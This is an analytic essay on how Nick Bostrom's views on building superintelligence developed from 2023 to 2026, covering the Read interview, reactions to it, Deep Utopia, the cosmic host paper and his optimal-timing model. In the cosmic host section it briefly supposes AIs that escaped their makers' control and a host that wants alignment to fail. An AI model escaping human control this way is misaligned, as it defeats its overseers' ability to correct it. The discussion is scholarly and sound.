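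Bostrom had been making this argument for twenty years. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he applied it to nanotechnology, which he feared people might use in war or terrorism, and concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to be the way to minimise overall risk. In *Superintelligence*, he discussed the order in which different technologies should arrive as part of a broader strategy. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, credit the book with the idea behind that strategy, which is to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. This part of the interview isn't evidence that he had changed his mind. If anything, he had become more cautious, since he told Read that the matter was "more complicated than that" because people need time to prepare for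 AI.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the size of the other risks matters. Suppose biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 10% risk of extinction, AI carries a 20% risk, and a successful superintelligence removes the other two risks completely. If AI comes first, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If AI comes last, humanity has to get through all three risks, and its chance of surviving is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%.

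Waiting may also make AI safer. If it reduces the AI risk to r, humanity survives with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − r), which exceeds 80% only if r is below about 1.2%. Safety researchers would have to eliminate nearly all of the AI risk to make up for the other two risks. If those are 2% each, waiting improves the odds of survival once r is below about 17%, a modest reduction from 20%.

| Illustrative case | Other two risks 10% each | Other two risks 2% each |
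|---|---|---|
| Survival if AI comes first, with a 20% risk | 80% | 80% |
| Survival if AI comes last, still with a 20% risk | 65% | 77% |
| AI risk below which coming last is better | 1.2% | 17% |
| Survival of the other two risks if nobody ever builds AI | 81% | 96% |

If the risks were 11% each, waiting until the end would not be justified even if AI were then perfectly safe, because humanity would have less than an 80% chance of surviving that long. Bostrom gave Read no figures for any of the three risks, so his argument shows that the order matters but not which order is best.

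The example also compares extremes. Few people who want a pause want to wait until biotechnology and nanotechnology are fully developed. Suppose that the 10% risks are spread evenly over fifty years. A six-month pause then exposes humanity to about 0.1% of extra risk from each technology, and it lowers the overall risk if it cuts the risk from AI by more than roughly 0.16 percentage points. A five-year pause would have to cut it by about 1.6 points. So the argument, though strong against a delay of centuries, gives little reason to oppose a short delay in which researchers make real progress.

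The assumption that AI will remove the other dangers is also questionable. Superintelligence might do so, but weaker systems come first and may make things worse. Bostrom implied this when he asked for tests to make sure that new models would not help anyone build a biological weapon. Mowshowitz expected AI to keep raising such risks more or less until AGI arrived. If he is right, hurrying towards superintelligence brings some of the biological risk forward before it removes the rest. One commenter on his post added that there are other ways to guard against pandemics and runaway nanotechnology, such as settlements beyond Earth, so only the extra protection from AI should count in its favor. Another thought that earlier technological revolutions would be useful practice for the hardest one. In the example, the first commenter's point implies that the other two risks are lower, and the second's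 implies that the risk from AI is lower if it comes last.

The argument is harder to use against a permanent ban. In 2003 Bostrom reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, people will probably develop it eventually, so they had better take the gamble early. Under a truly permanent ban, they would never take it. On the invented figures, humanity would then have an 81% chance of surviving the other two technologies, slightly better than the 80% it gets by building AI first. If those two technologies were less risky, the ban would do far better. Bostrom could reply that new dangers would keep appearing over a thousand years without superintelligence, which would lower the 81%. But his main objection has to be his judgement that permanent stagnation is itself an existential catastrophe. A reader who does not share that judgement can accept everything he says about the order of technologies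 and still prefer the ban.

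## How commentators read the 2023 interview

UnHerd titled the video of the interview "How AI Will Lead to Tyranny". The Browser's *Nick Things*, a page of recommended reading, picked out Bostrom's argument that AI should arrive before a revolution in biotechnology. Jordan Chase-Young, who posted the partial transcript on the day the interview came out, announced that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk. Many people who wanted rapid AI development adopted Chase-Young's version and welcomed Bostrom to their side. Several people who feared AI replied that they disagreed with almost nothing he had said.

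### The interview as a recantation

Chase-Young opened the post with "FINALLY" and wrote that Bostrom regretted his focus on AI risk and now worried that a "fearful herd mentality" would lead people to crush AI and destroy their future. The evidence for the regret is one "yeah", which Bostrom followed with reasons why the focus had been right. Bostrom did express the worry about a herd mentality, but Chase-Young's introduction left out that he thought a permanent ban unlikely and wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the description highly misleading, though short of a lie, and thanked Chase-Young for including a long transcript that let anyone check the description.

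Louis Anslow, another critic of AI alarm, wrote the next day that Bostrom was admitting that the panic "feels out of control right now". Anslow got the timing wrong, because Bostrom was describing a stampede that might come later.

The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* embeds Anslow's post and says under its headline that Bostrom has done "an about-face". The article's text is more measured, and reports that he still thought concern too low and a ban unlikely. But it also describes him as worrying, like Oppenheimer, about a panic that his own rhetoric had fuelled, whereas he told Read that people had become worried mainly because they saw the GPT models improve. It says he considered a ban less likely than an AI turning on humanity, a comparison that appears in neither published version of the interview. The headline refers to "doomers" in the plural, but Bostrom is the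 only one the article presents as admitting anything. It cites the other two, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, as people who had not softened at all.

The Daily Beast adds an argument that Bostrom had not made to Read, that overreaction has happened before. Fear of nuclear power held back a low-carbon source of energy for half a century, and exaggerated fears about genetically modified crops made malnutrition worse in poor countries. These cases support Bostrom's claim that public alarm can do great damage, but they are weaker evidence that it could lead to a permanent ban, because France and China built many reactors while other countries were closing theirs. The article also dismisses the danger from superintelligence as purely theoretical, but the same objection applies to a permanent worldwide ban on a major technology.

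The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen responded only with "FFS", which Mowshowitz thought was the only reaction he had seen from that side that did not misrepresent Bostrom. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* quotes a manifesto in which Andreessen had written that any slowing of AI will cost lives and that such preventable deaths are "a form of murder". Someone who believes this will still see a philosopher who asks for a little more concern as an opponent.

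### Cowen, Thiel and the Antichrist

On his blog, the economist Tyler Cowen linked to Chase-Young's post with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist." He was referring to Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Thiel had called Bostrom the Antichrist several times, apparently without irony.

*EA as Antichrist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs Thiel's reasoning. Thiel expects the Antichrist, who may be a system or an ideology rather than a person, to promise peace and safety but deliver a stagnant world state. He also thinks progress has nearly stopped everywhere except in computing, so anyone who wanted stagnation would have to restrain AI. He accepts that AI is dangerous but considers a society without growth more dangerous, because people would fight over a fixed stock of goods and end up under authoritarian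 rule.

Cowen's joke was apt in one respect, because the permanent ban that Bostrom had just warned of closely resembles Thiel's stagnant state. But Bostrom had already described a technology-suppressing world government as an existential risk in 2002, so the interview did not bring him closer to Thiel on this point. He also did not take back the passages on global governance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Peter Robinson quoted one of them to Thiel during a discussion of the Antichrist in Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, recorded in October 2024. In the later lectures covered in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, Thiel's examples of an Antichrist were Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

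Cowen had his own reasons to see Bostrom as an ally. In a column he excerpted that month on Marginal Revolution (2023), he wrote that AI was more likely to lower existential risk overall than to raise it, since humanity already faces many dangers and needs better science to limit them. He admitted that nobody has a scientific way to measure this. Bostrom argued similarly for having AI before advanced biotechnology, but added that people need time to prepare. By Mowshowitz's account, Cowen had also essentially argued that nobody can prevent AGI for very long. If that is right, Bostrom's fear of a permanent ban is groundless, and Cowen had little reason to welcome it.

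### Those who heard little new

Mowshowitz separated four claims in the part of the interview that Chase-Young had transcribed:

- Never building AGI would be tragic.
- There is now a small chance that people will overshoot and never build it.
- Bostrom regrets having concentrated on the risks.
- Humanity faces other existential risks, which AGI could help prevent.

Mowshowitz thought only the regret was unusual among people worried about AI. Yudkowsky, who had called for shutting down AI development, had himself affirmed the first and last claims. On the second claim, Mowshowitz put the chance that humanity never builds AGI between 1% and 10%, assuming AGI is not especially hard to build and civilisation survives the next few decades.

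Mowshowitz said that if the only choices were to build AGI or to give it up forever, the highest risk of extinction he would accept was above 2% but far below 50%, and far below the risk he then expected. Bostrom gave Read no comparable figure, so it is hard to say whether the two men disagreed about the choice itself or only about which error most needed a warning. Mowshowitz did see a substantial shift in Bostrom's emphasis, because Bostrom had replied "not any time soon" when asked in an older question-and-answer session whether to build AI.

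Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky founded, which is known for its pessimism about AI. In June 2022, he had written that its leaders thought never building AGI would be the worst catastrophe in history and would mean losing nearly all of the future's value. That is a stronger claim than any Bostrom made to Read. Bensinger disagreed with Bostrom because he thought people were much more likely to do too little than too much, and that doing too little would be far worse.

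He even expected some overreaction if things went well. The realistic futures he described in which humanity survives were usually ones where society was too cautious and took much too long to build AGI, because real successes are messy. Mowshowitz similarly expected that in most worlds where people survived, he would at some point complain that AI regulations had gone too far. On this view, signs of excessive caution are no reason to stop pressing for more caution. Bostrom could accept this for temporary delays, but he warned about a permanent one, which Bensinger also counted as a catastrophe.

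Bensinger wondered whether the difference arose because Bostrom thought governments could easily regulate hardware and software, or because he thought the risk from superintelligence was not very high. Only the second explanation would mean that Bostrom's estimate of the danger had fallen, and the interview gives it little support, since he called AI more dangerous than most people had realised. Mowshowitz suspected that Chase-Young's framing had also led Bensinger to overestimate the change. Bensinger said Bostrom was worried about "a strong chance" of overreaction, but Bostrom had twice called it unlikely.

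### Could a ban happen, and could it last?

Mowshowitz complained that some opponents of caution switch between two arguments as it suits them: that nobody can stop AI, so trying to slow it only makes things worse, and that people could stop it so easily that any talk of danger might end it for good. Both could be true of different measures, since a country might paralyze its own companies with regulation without affecting anyone else's. But a permanent ban requires control over everybody. Mowshowitz thought that getting everyone even to pause would be incredibly hard, and that nobody yet knew how to stop AI even by blunt means.

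Bostrom's best reply is that the surveillance he described to Read could also expose developers whom no police force today would find. But it would not get rival states to agree on a ban in the first place.

Mowshowitz doubts that societies get stuck on one path for very long, even if they agree to ban AI. He attributed part of his disagreement with Bostrom to Bostrom's habit of thinking in terms of permanent equilibria, which is common among philosophers who study the far future. A commenter on *Bostrom Goes Unheard* cited the many social changes of the past hundred years as a reason to expect that a ban would eventually end.

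Simple arithmetic supports the doubters. If a ban has a 5% chance of collapsing in any decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 0.6%. At 1% per decade it is about 37%, and at 0.1% about 90%. Prohibitions that depend on public opinion surely collapse more often than that. For a ban to be permanent, Bostrom's lock-in would have to reduce the chance of repeal almost to zero and keep it there. The regimes enforcing the ban would have to survive wars, succession struggles and changes of mind among their rulers, none of which he discussed with Read.

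### Can people correct an overshoot?

The same commenter argued that people should much prefer too much caution to too little, because they would have a thousand years to correct excessive caution, while building a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Mowshowitz similarly wrote that never building AGI would be tragic, but far less tragic than everyone dying.

Bostrom answered in the interview that the lock-in would prevent any correction and that another technology might cause extinction while people waited. Mowshowitz did not think the other technologies were that close. He expected decades to pass before synthetic biology or nanotechnology worried him more than nuclear war, unless AI itself brought the danger forward. If those dangers are decades away, people could wait ten or twenty years too long and still recover.

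Bostrom could also have answered, from his earlier work, that a century-long ban would end too late for nearly everyone alive when it began. The asymmetry between the two mistakes is therefore much clearer on the impersonal view than on the person-affecting view. Extinction would still be worse than such a ban for most people now alive, because they would also lose the years they could otherwise expect to live.

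### More than one dial

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, objected to how both sides had framed the matter. He wrote that there is no "single big dial" for the reaction to AI, and that talking as if there were hides most of what matters. He expected society to underreact and overreact at once, taking dramatic steps that help little while neglecting simple ones that would help a lot.

Mowshowitz feared that rules would take away the everyday benefits of AI and leave the most dangerous development alone. Governments might, for example, forbid AI systems to give medical advice but let companies train ever more powerful models without checks. People would then lose a useful service and be no safer from extinction. He thought the right amount of concern depends on how well people respond to it, because they need less alarm to be safe when their precautions are better aimed.

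Bostrom did speak as if concern about AI were a single quantity when he said he wanted it to reach its optimal level and stop. But his remark about the wrecking ball suggests a good answer to Miles, that even advocates who choose precise policies cannot control what a frightened public will do. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post shared this pessimism and thought that almost all public advocacy about AI doom was harmful because it would turn the subject into a partisan fight. Mowshowitz argued instead that political pressure would grow anyway, and would focus on the wrong dangers unless people spoke loudly about the right ones.

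### Critics who reject the future Bostrom wants

The philosopher Émile Torres criticises both longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. In a Truthdig article published shortly after the interview, though not about it, Torres called their quarrel a family dispute and argued that they have more in common than either side admits. Both hope to spread through space and to see humanity give way to something greater, and they differ mainly over whether AGI is likely to kill everyone first. Torres quoted Bostrom's statement that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe, and Bensinger's joke that the word for an accelerationist about everything except a few very dangerous technologies is "doomer". If Torres is right, it is unsurprising that Bostrom warned against never building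 AI. This is useful support for Mowshowitz's reading because Torres has no interest in defending Bostrom.

Torres disagrees with all of them about whether a ban would be a catastrophe. In *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, a Truthdig article from earlier in 2023, Torres rejects the ideal of technological maturity on which Bostrom's notion of existential risk depends. Torres doesn't think it would be a tragedy if 10⁵⁸ possible digital people never existed, and thinks pursuing such a future would harm many people who do exist. Torres agrees that extinction in the ordinary sense would be terrible, but finds no plausible account of how an AGI could cause it and thinks the debate distracts from the harm AI companies already do.

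Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres's habit of treating these movements as one bundle, argues that there is nothing sinister about people finding purpose in trying to improve the world. That is fair, but it does not show that other people should want the same future. Bostrom told Read that everyone exposed to the risk should share in the gains, which partly answers the complaint about who would be left out. He also called the feuds between people with different worries about AI unnecessary, since all the worries need attention. But he said almost nothing about what living in the "really great futures" would be like, and someone who doubts that they would be great has little reason to regret losing them.

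## 2024: Deep Utopia and life in a solved world

A few months after the interview with Read, Bostrom published *Deep Utopia* (2024), a long book about life in a really great future. In it, he asks what people would do, and what would give their lives a point, if technology had already solved every practical problem. People would lose less under a permanent ban on AI if such a life would be empty.

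### What Bostrom takes for granted

Bostrom assumes a solved world in *Deep Utopia* and does not argue that one is coming. When he announced the book, he asked readers to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth and power it brings. He discussed this assumption with the mathematician Spencer Greenberg in *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)*, an August 2024 podcast episode from Clearer Thinking. For the assumption to hold, people would have to solve the alignment problem, keep one another from using well-behaved AI for war and oppression, and treat digital minds decently if any turn out to matter morally. Bostrom said that the book "just brackets all of that" so that he could ask what comes next.

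Bostrom does not estimate humanity's chance of getting through all this. Readers who put it at 5% and readers who put it at 95% could both agree with everything he says about life afterwards, so the book is not evidence that he had come to think AI less dangerous.

### From plenty to redundancy

Utopias have usually been about having enough. Bostrom told Greenberg that a medieval peasant would have been amazed by a land of plenty, where people could feast and rest as much as they liked, but that many people now have full fridges and free weekends and do not feel they live in paradise. Plenty has not ended work either. Almost a century ago the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people would be four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. Bostrom thinks people now work perhaps 25% less than they did then. They have spent most of their gains on consumption,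 partly to keep up with one another. If two billionaires each want the world's largest yacht, economic growth cannot satisfy both.

Bostrom expects work to end because nobody would pay for it, not because people would have everything they want. If AI can do nearly every job better and more cheaply, someone who wants a bigger yacht cannot get it by working harder. He allows for some exceptions but thinks the result would be close to full unemployment.

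Bostrom considers the loss of paid work the easier problem. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Bostrom calls it shallow redundancy. Bostrom's remedy is a culture that teaches people to use leisure well, through such things as art, sport, conversation, nature and spiritual life. Some past societies came close to having such a culture, and Hammerton finds this part of the book persuasive.

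Deep redundancy is worse, because it affects leisure too. A retired person today still has to exercise to stay fit and study to learn Italian. In the world Bostrom imagines, tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and an AI could put Italian directly into their brains. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what’s left* adds that in the book's more radical scenario AI is also better at bringing up children. Bostrom calls this condition post-instrumental, meaning that nobody needs to make an effort to get anything. He compared it to an insect losing its exoskeleton, because the things people have to do, from earning the rent to brushing their teeth, give shape to their lives. He wondered whether people without these tasks would become "contented pleasure blobs".

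### What could still be worth doing

Bostrom answered Greenberg by starting with an empty life and adding one kind of value at a time. He began with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture drug addicts. He said it might be the most important good, though there is little of intellectual interest to say about it. He then added what he calls experience texture, the content that comes with the pleasure, such as beauty or the understanding of some truth. A solved world could supply both in extreme amounts.

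Someone enjoying them might still be doing nothing, so Bostrom next added activity, which some people value for its own sake. Activity needs a goal, and people can make one up, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. Golfers, for example, want to get the ball in the hole by hitting it with a club. Because hitting it themselves is part of the goal, they can't achieve it by handing the job to a machine.

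Other goals arise from ties between people. If a friend you care about wants you to do something yourself, you have a reason to do it that you did not invent, and no AI can do it for you. Bostrom admitted that this bare example was "a bit hokey", but he thinks traditions work similarly, since a community that left its rituals to robots would not be keeping them up. He also suspects that, as daylight hides the stars, the need to prevent so much suffering hides many quieter values, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape.

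In a solved world, some reasons to exercise would disappear and others would remain. Suppose a woman runs every morning, partly for her heart. Once robots look after her heart overnight, running no longer improves her health. Technology could also give her the runner's elation, and even the sight of the sunrise from the hill, while she lay in bed. But if her goal is to run ten kilometres without technical help, she still has to get up and run. If her brother likes running with her, or her town has held the same race for two centuries, she also has a reason that comes from other people.

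Raising a child is a harder case. A golfer who insists on using a club harms nobody by choosing an inefficient method. A father who insists on bringing up his daughter himself, when an AI would do it better, may be putting his own sense of purpose ahead of her welfare. To justify his choice, he needs a reason that concerns her, either that she wants him in particular or that a parent's love is good for her in a way that no substitute could be. Such a reason is plausible for love and bedtime stories, but less so for teaching her mathematics or noticing that she is ill. AI would then take over much of what parents now do for their children, as it would paid work.

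### Whether that would be enough

Hammerton's most serious objection is that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against what people would lose. Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a life with less meaning. To show that they would, he needs an account of how much each kind of value contributes to a good life, and Hammerton finds none in the book.

Bostrom's other answer is that life in a solved world might not lack meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz argues that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. People whose efforts are redundant could not have meaningful lives on this theory. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, with better opportunities to do so than anyone has now, and asks why that should not be enough. He then sets out his own theory,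 "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", on which a person can have a meaningful life without producing anything. Hammerton considers it a respectable contender but notes that Bostrom does not defend it systematically against its rivals. Someone who already agrees with Metz therefore has no strong reason to adopt Bostrom's theory instead.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander doubted that even the activities Bostrom thought would survive in a solved world would do so. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he imagined a world where scientists understand genetics and training completely. A computer could then tell every weightlifter exactly how much he could lift in two years, and the contest would come down to who missed the fewest sessions. If people had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best one. Religion, another of Bostrom's sources of purpose, might fare no better,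 because very intelligent people might work out which faith, if any, was true. Alexander's preferred remedy, which Bostrom mentions only in passing, was to create zones where the helpful technology is switched off and a climber who falls really dies. He also complained that none of the book's many stories is set in utopia, which would have been a good test of whether anyone can imagine living there.

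In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objects to Bostrom's starting point. He thinks it quite unlikely that creatures like us would long stay rich, at peace and in full control of a world containing far more capable beings. He also doubts that whoever lived in it would share the values of a present-day Western academic. Bostrom could accept the first point, since he only supposes that things go well. The second is a bigger problem for him, because if people in that future have quite different values, showing that people like Bostrom could be happy there is little evidence of how good it would be for its inhabitants.

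These doubts affect how much risk is worth taking to reach a solved world. As an invented example, suppose extinction is worth 0, life continuing forever without superintelligence is worth 1, and a solved world is worth V. If people must choose between building superintelligence, with a risk r of extinction, and never building it, they should build it when (1 − r) × V is greater than 1, or when r is below 1 − 1/V. The highest acceptable risk is 20% if a solved world is a quarter better than ours, 50% if it is twice as good, and 90% if it is ten times as good. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether never building AI would be a tragedy, because one expects more from utopia.

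Bostrom can defend a high value for V without entering the argument about meaning. He told Greenberg that ending what now plagues human and animal lives would possibly be reason enough on its own. He then set this point aside because it is the easy part of the case and the book is about the hard part. But the easy part may be more persuasive to someone deciding on a ban. Its weakness is that ordinary medicine and economic growth might remove some of the same suffering without superintelligence, though later.

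### What he said about his reasons

Bostrom told Greenberg more than once that he wanted to examine utopia rather than sell it. He wanted to include the parts that many people find repellent, such as friendships with AI companions designed to be better company than humans. If things go well, he said, someone will eventually have to decide what people want from the future, perhaps a group in an AI company, a government, or humanity as a whole. He hoped they would read the book first and approach the decision in a generous and playful frame of mind, which he jokingly called the book's secret purpose. He also said that people should still spend most of their time making sure they get that far without destroying themselves.

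Will Knight interviewed Bostrom for WIRED the same year. The Decoder's *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways* reports that Bostrom told Knight a superintelligence able to do everything would undermine much of what people now regard as the point of human existence, though he remained optimistic. Asked about the dangers of AI, he said that after decades of work he still felt "very in the dark", because it is hard to tell what makes things better or worse. His answer suggests that he had not decided that the danger was exaggerated or that governments should speed up.

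Bostrom's worry about never building superintelligence was news when he spoke to Read, but by September 2024 it was a regular topic in his conversations. In *AI Utopia*, Harris (2024) describes a discussion with him about "the twin concerns" of failed alignment and failure to make progress. That phrase does not indicate which of the two Bostrom thought more likely.

Greenberg asked Bostrom whether humanity could reach utopia without superintelligent AI. Bostrom replied that in principle it could get most, or perhaps almost all, of the same benefits, since programmers with unlimited time could write separate software for each task that people now do. But he thought that if humanity does reach utopia, it will realistically be through AI, which is much easier to build than thousands of special programs. His answer is weaker than his earlier claim to Read that all the paths to really great futures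 lead through superintelligence. It also complicates his case against a ban, because a ban on superintelligence alone would not cause permanent stagnation, as he had defined it, if people could still reach technological maturity slowly by another route. The ban would cause permanent stagnation if some other disaster struck before they got there, or if whoever enforced the ban blocked that route as well.

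Greenberg also asked whether AI progress since 2014 had changed Bostrom's views. Bostrom said that *Superintelligence* had, in broad terms, held up really well and that he had not changed his mind, though he could now see more detail. He had been surprised by how human-like language models were, so much so that a pep talk could improve their work. He was answering quickly in a closing round of short questions and gave no probabilities, but this was his most direct statement in 2024 on whether his view of the danger had changed.

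In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, a repost of the same conversation, Bostrom says he handles moral uncertainty by imagining a parliament in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable he thinks it is. The delegates bargain, so a theory with few delegates can still win on a matter it treats as very important by giving way on others. When one of his later papers works out what a single moral view implies, it is therefore closer to a statement of that view's position than to his overall judgment.

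### The story of a turn

Most coverage of the book was about its contrast with *Superintelligence*. Arena Magazine titled its piece *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*. The headline of *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson's (2024) interview for the Independent, said that Bostrom thought technology could bring utopia "after warning Elon Musk about a superintelligent catastrophe". Alexander wrote that a man famous for asking what happens if technology is really bad was now asking what happens if it is really good. Bostrom encouraged the contrast on his own page for the book, where he recalls that his last one was about AI going wrong and asks, "But what if things go right?"

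This accurately describes his subject matter but is misleading about his beliefs, because someone can study success without thinking it has become more likely. The subject was also not new for him, given his transhumanist past. By contrast, The Decoder's headline presented the loss of purpose as a subtler way AI might end humanity, which shows how much in the book a pessimist could use.

The Economist made a more serious mistake when it told readers that Bostrom, in his last book, had given humanity a one-in-six chance of being wiped out within a century. That figure is from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by his Oxford colleague Toby Ord. Anyone who took it for Bostrom's 2014 estimate would start from the wrong number when judging how far his views had moved.

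A more interesting suggestion came from Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review on a personal blog. The reviewer presumed that Bostrom was describing his hopes in order to reduce the risk that fear of AI would lead to something like the Butlerian Jihad, the crusade in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels after which thinking machines are forbidden. This fits what Bostrom had told Read about a stampede, but it fits less well with the book, much of which is about what people might lose even if everything went right. A campaigner against a ban would surely have put the cures for disease first. Bostrom gave other reasons in 2024, though he spoke about his motives again in 2026.

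### The cosmic host

Bostrom's working paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) also gives a reason for building superintelligence even if humans gain nothing from it. He argues that there are probably beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence, and he calls them the cosmic host. They might be ancient civilisations in an infinite universe, the operators of a simulation we live in, superintelligences in other universes, or a god.

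These beings may have norms, either because advanced minds come to want similar things or because they have found ways to cooperate. They could cooperate without contact, each predicting what the others would do and adjusting its own conduct. Bostrom thinks people would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. Similarly, if everyone else in a railway sleeping compartment wants the window open, you should probably leave it open, even if you are strong enough to shut it.

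Humans currently neither know what the host wants nor have much power to act on it. A superintelligence could work out the host's norms and act on them throughout our part of the universe. The host may therefore want us to build one, if it expects the result to be better than our having none. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence that shared the host's aims would pose little risk to the host, because it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist.

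The argument favors only a cooperative superintelligence, since an antagonistic one might be worse for the host than none. But a superintelligence that suits the host may not suit people. Bostrom suggests it could be technically easier to give a superintelligence modest, easily satisfied goals, which would make it a good neighbour in the cosmos, than to align it fully with what humans want. He also considers a case in which most of the host consists of AIs that escaped their makers' control and all ended up with the same goal. Such a host might prefer our alignment efforts to fail too.

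Bostrom qualifies nearly every step with "may" or "might" and gives no numbers. One obvious weak point is the assumption that the host wants anything in particular. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that he admits the host's members could want conflicting things but then treats their preferences as similar enough to discuss as one. If their preferences don't overlap, there is nothing definite to obey. The argument is best taken as Bostrom presents it, as a reason for humility about human interests. It is too uncertain to count for much in a decision about a ban.

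### Which delays the host might mind

The part about timing is more useful because much of it would hold even without a host. Bostrom considers three effects of delay. The first is the passage of time itself, including the deaths of about 60 million people a year. He estimates that people now alive make up about 5% of everyone who has ever lived, so a year's deaths come to roughly 0.04% of that total. He tentatively concludes that such losses would be comparatively unimportant to the host. In his fable about the dragon, he had argued that the same deaths made a cure for ageing an urgent moral imperative. The two texts are consistent because the fable presents the viewpoint of the people who are dying, while here he considers how their deaths would matter to beings who have seen countless generations die.

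The second effect of delay is on what kind of superintelligence people eventually build, and Bostrom cannot say whether this effect would be good or bad. More time might allow researchers to solve alignment, but computing power would accumulate in the meantime, which might make the eventual takeoff more explosive and harder to control.

That leaves the effect on whether people ever build it, which he thinks both important and moderately clear. Most delays, in his view, make permanent failure more likely. He grants that there are exceptions, since a race could cause a war that ended the whole enterprise. He illustrates the difference between delays with two pauses, each lasting six months:

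- A company with a year's lead works out how to build superintelligence and chooses to wait while it checks its safety measures again.
- Shortly before anyone can build superintelligence, campaigners persuade world leaders to forbid everyone to run advanced AI models.

The company's pause will probably end by itself because its competitors are catching up, but the moratorium might not. Opinion could harden while it was in force, and the agencies enforcing it would gain staff, influence and an interest in continuing it. This imagined moratorium is stricter than the pause requested in the 2023 open letter and comes much later. Still, Bostrom had now explained how a short pause could become a long one, which he had not done in the interview with Read.

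His preferred pause has a drawback that he does not discuss there. Close rivals keep the company's pause from becoming permanent, but they also force it to end whether or not the checks are finished. If making the system safe takes two years and the company has a one-year lead, only an agreement that binds its rivals would provide the second year.

The draft also contains the best evidence from 2024 that Bostrom had raised his estimate of the danger of waiting. In *Superintelligence* he had thought that a decade's wait would add very little risk. He now wrote that the yearly risk of extinction was still quite low, but that the yearly risk of permanent stagnation "may not be that low", and he expected both to rise markedly as AI and other technologies advanced. One reason was that the AI-enforced lock-in he had described to Read might soon become feasible for the first time in history. He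 did not say that building superintelligence had become less dangerous.

He warned that such a lock-in might already have begun without anyone noticing, just as a supertanker glides on for a while after its engine has been destroyed. He may be right, but the claim is as hard to test as his treacherous turn, because even years of rapid progress in AI would not show that progress was secure. People therefore have little evidence about either risk and have to weigh the two largely by judgement.

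In the draft, Bostrom gives no figure for how much extra risk of catastrophe people should accept to avoid stagnation, and he does not recommend for or against any actual law. He writes that the host may well prefer people to solve alignment first, as long as the wait does not make permanent failure significantly more likely. He also says in his conclusions that he has not tried to weigh everything that matters to the decision.

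## 2026: a model of how long to wait before building superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published in February, Bostrom (2026) calculated how high a risk of extinction people should accept to get superintelligence, and how long they should wait while safety work reduces that risk. His draft on the cosmic host had no such figures. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduced the abstract the same month, including its claim that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. That claim depends on the moral view he took and on a few very uncertain numbers.

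### What he left out

Bostrom took the person-affecting view throughout, so his figures give no weight to future people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. He also set aside what he calls arcane considerations, including aliens, the possibility that we live in a simulation, deals between superintelligences, and digital minds that matter morally. The cosmic host belongs in this category. He thinks these considerations are relevant and important but would have obscured some simpler points.

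When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had planned a second analysis from the impersonal view but put it off because the paper was already long, and said it "might never get done". This is a large omission, since he had found in *Astronomical Waste* that, on the impersonal view, one percentage point of risk matters more than a delay of ten million years.

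### Surgery or Russian roulette

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had recently published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. He prefers this to other writers' comparison with Russian roulette, which implies that anyone who declines to play is safe. Without the operation, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, and that risk adds up. The patient may die during surgery, but could gain many years of better health. Whether and when to operate depends partly on how good life would be afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon may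 soon be available.

The analogy shows that refusing has a downside, but it exaggerates the urgency. The patient has only months to live without surgery, whereas the average person in Bostrom's calculations has 40 years left. A heart patient with 40 years left would want to know how much safer the operation was likely to become.

In the copy of the paper on his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" from the comparison that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong copy he writes that this "becomes plausible". The weaker wording is better because the result depends on how long and how well people would live after a successful launch.

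### Now or never

The simplest calculation in the paper assumes that the only choices are to launch superintelligence today or never. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy without it at 40 years, since people live to about 73 on average and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live for about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

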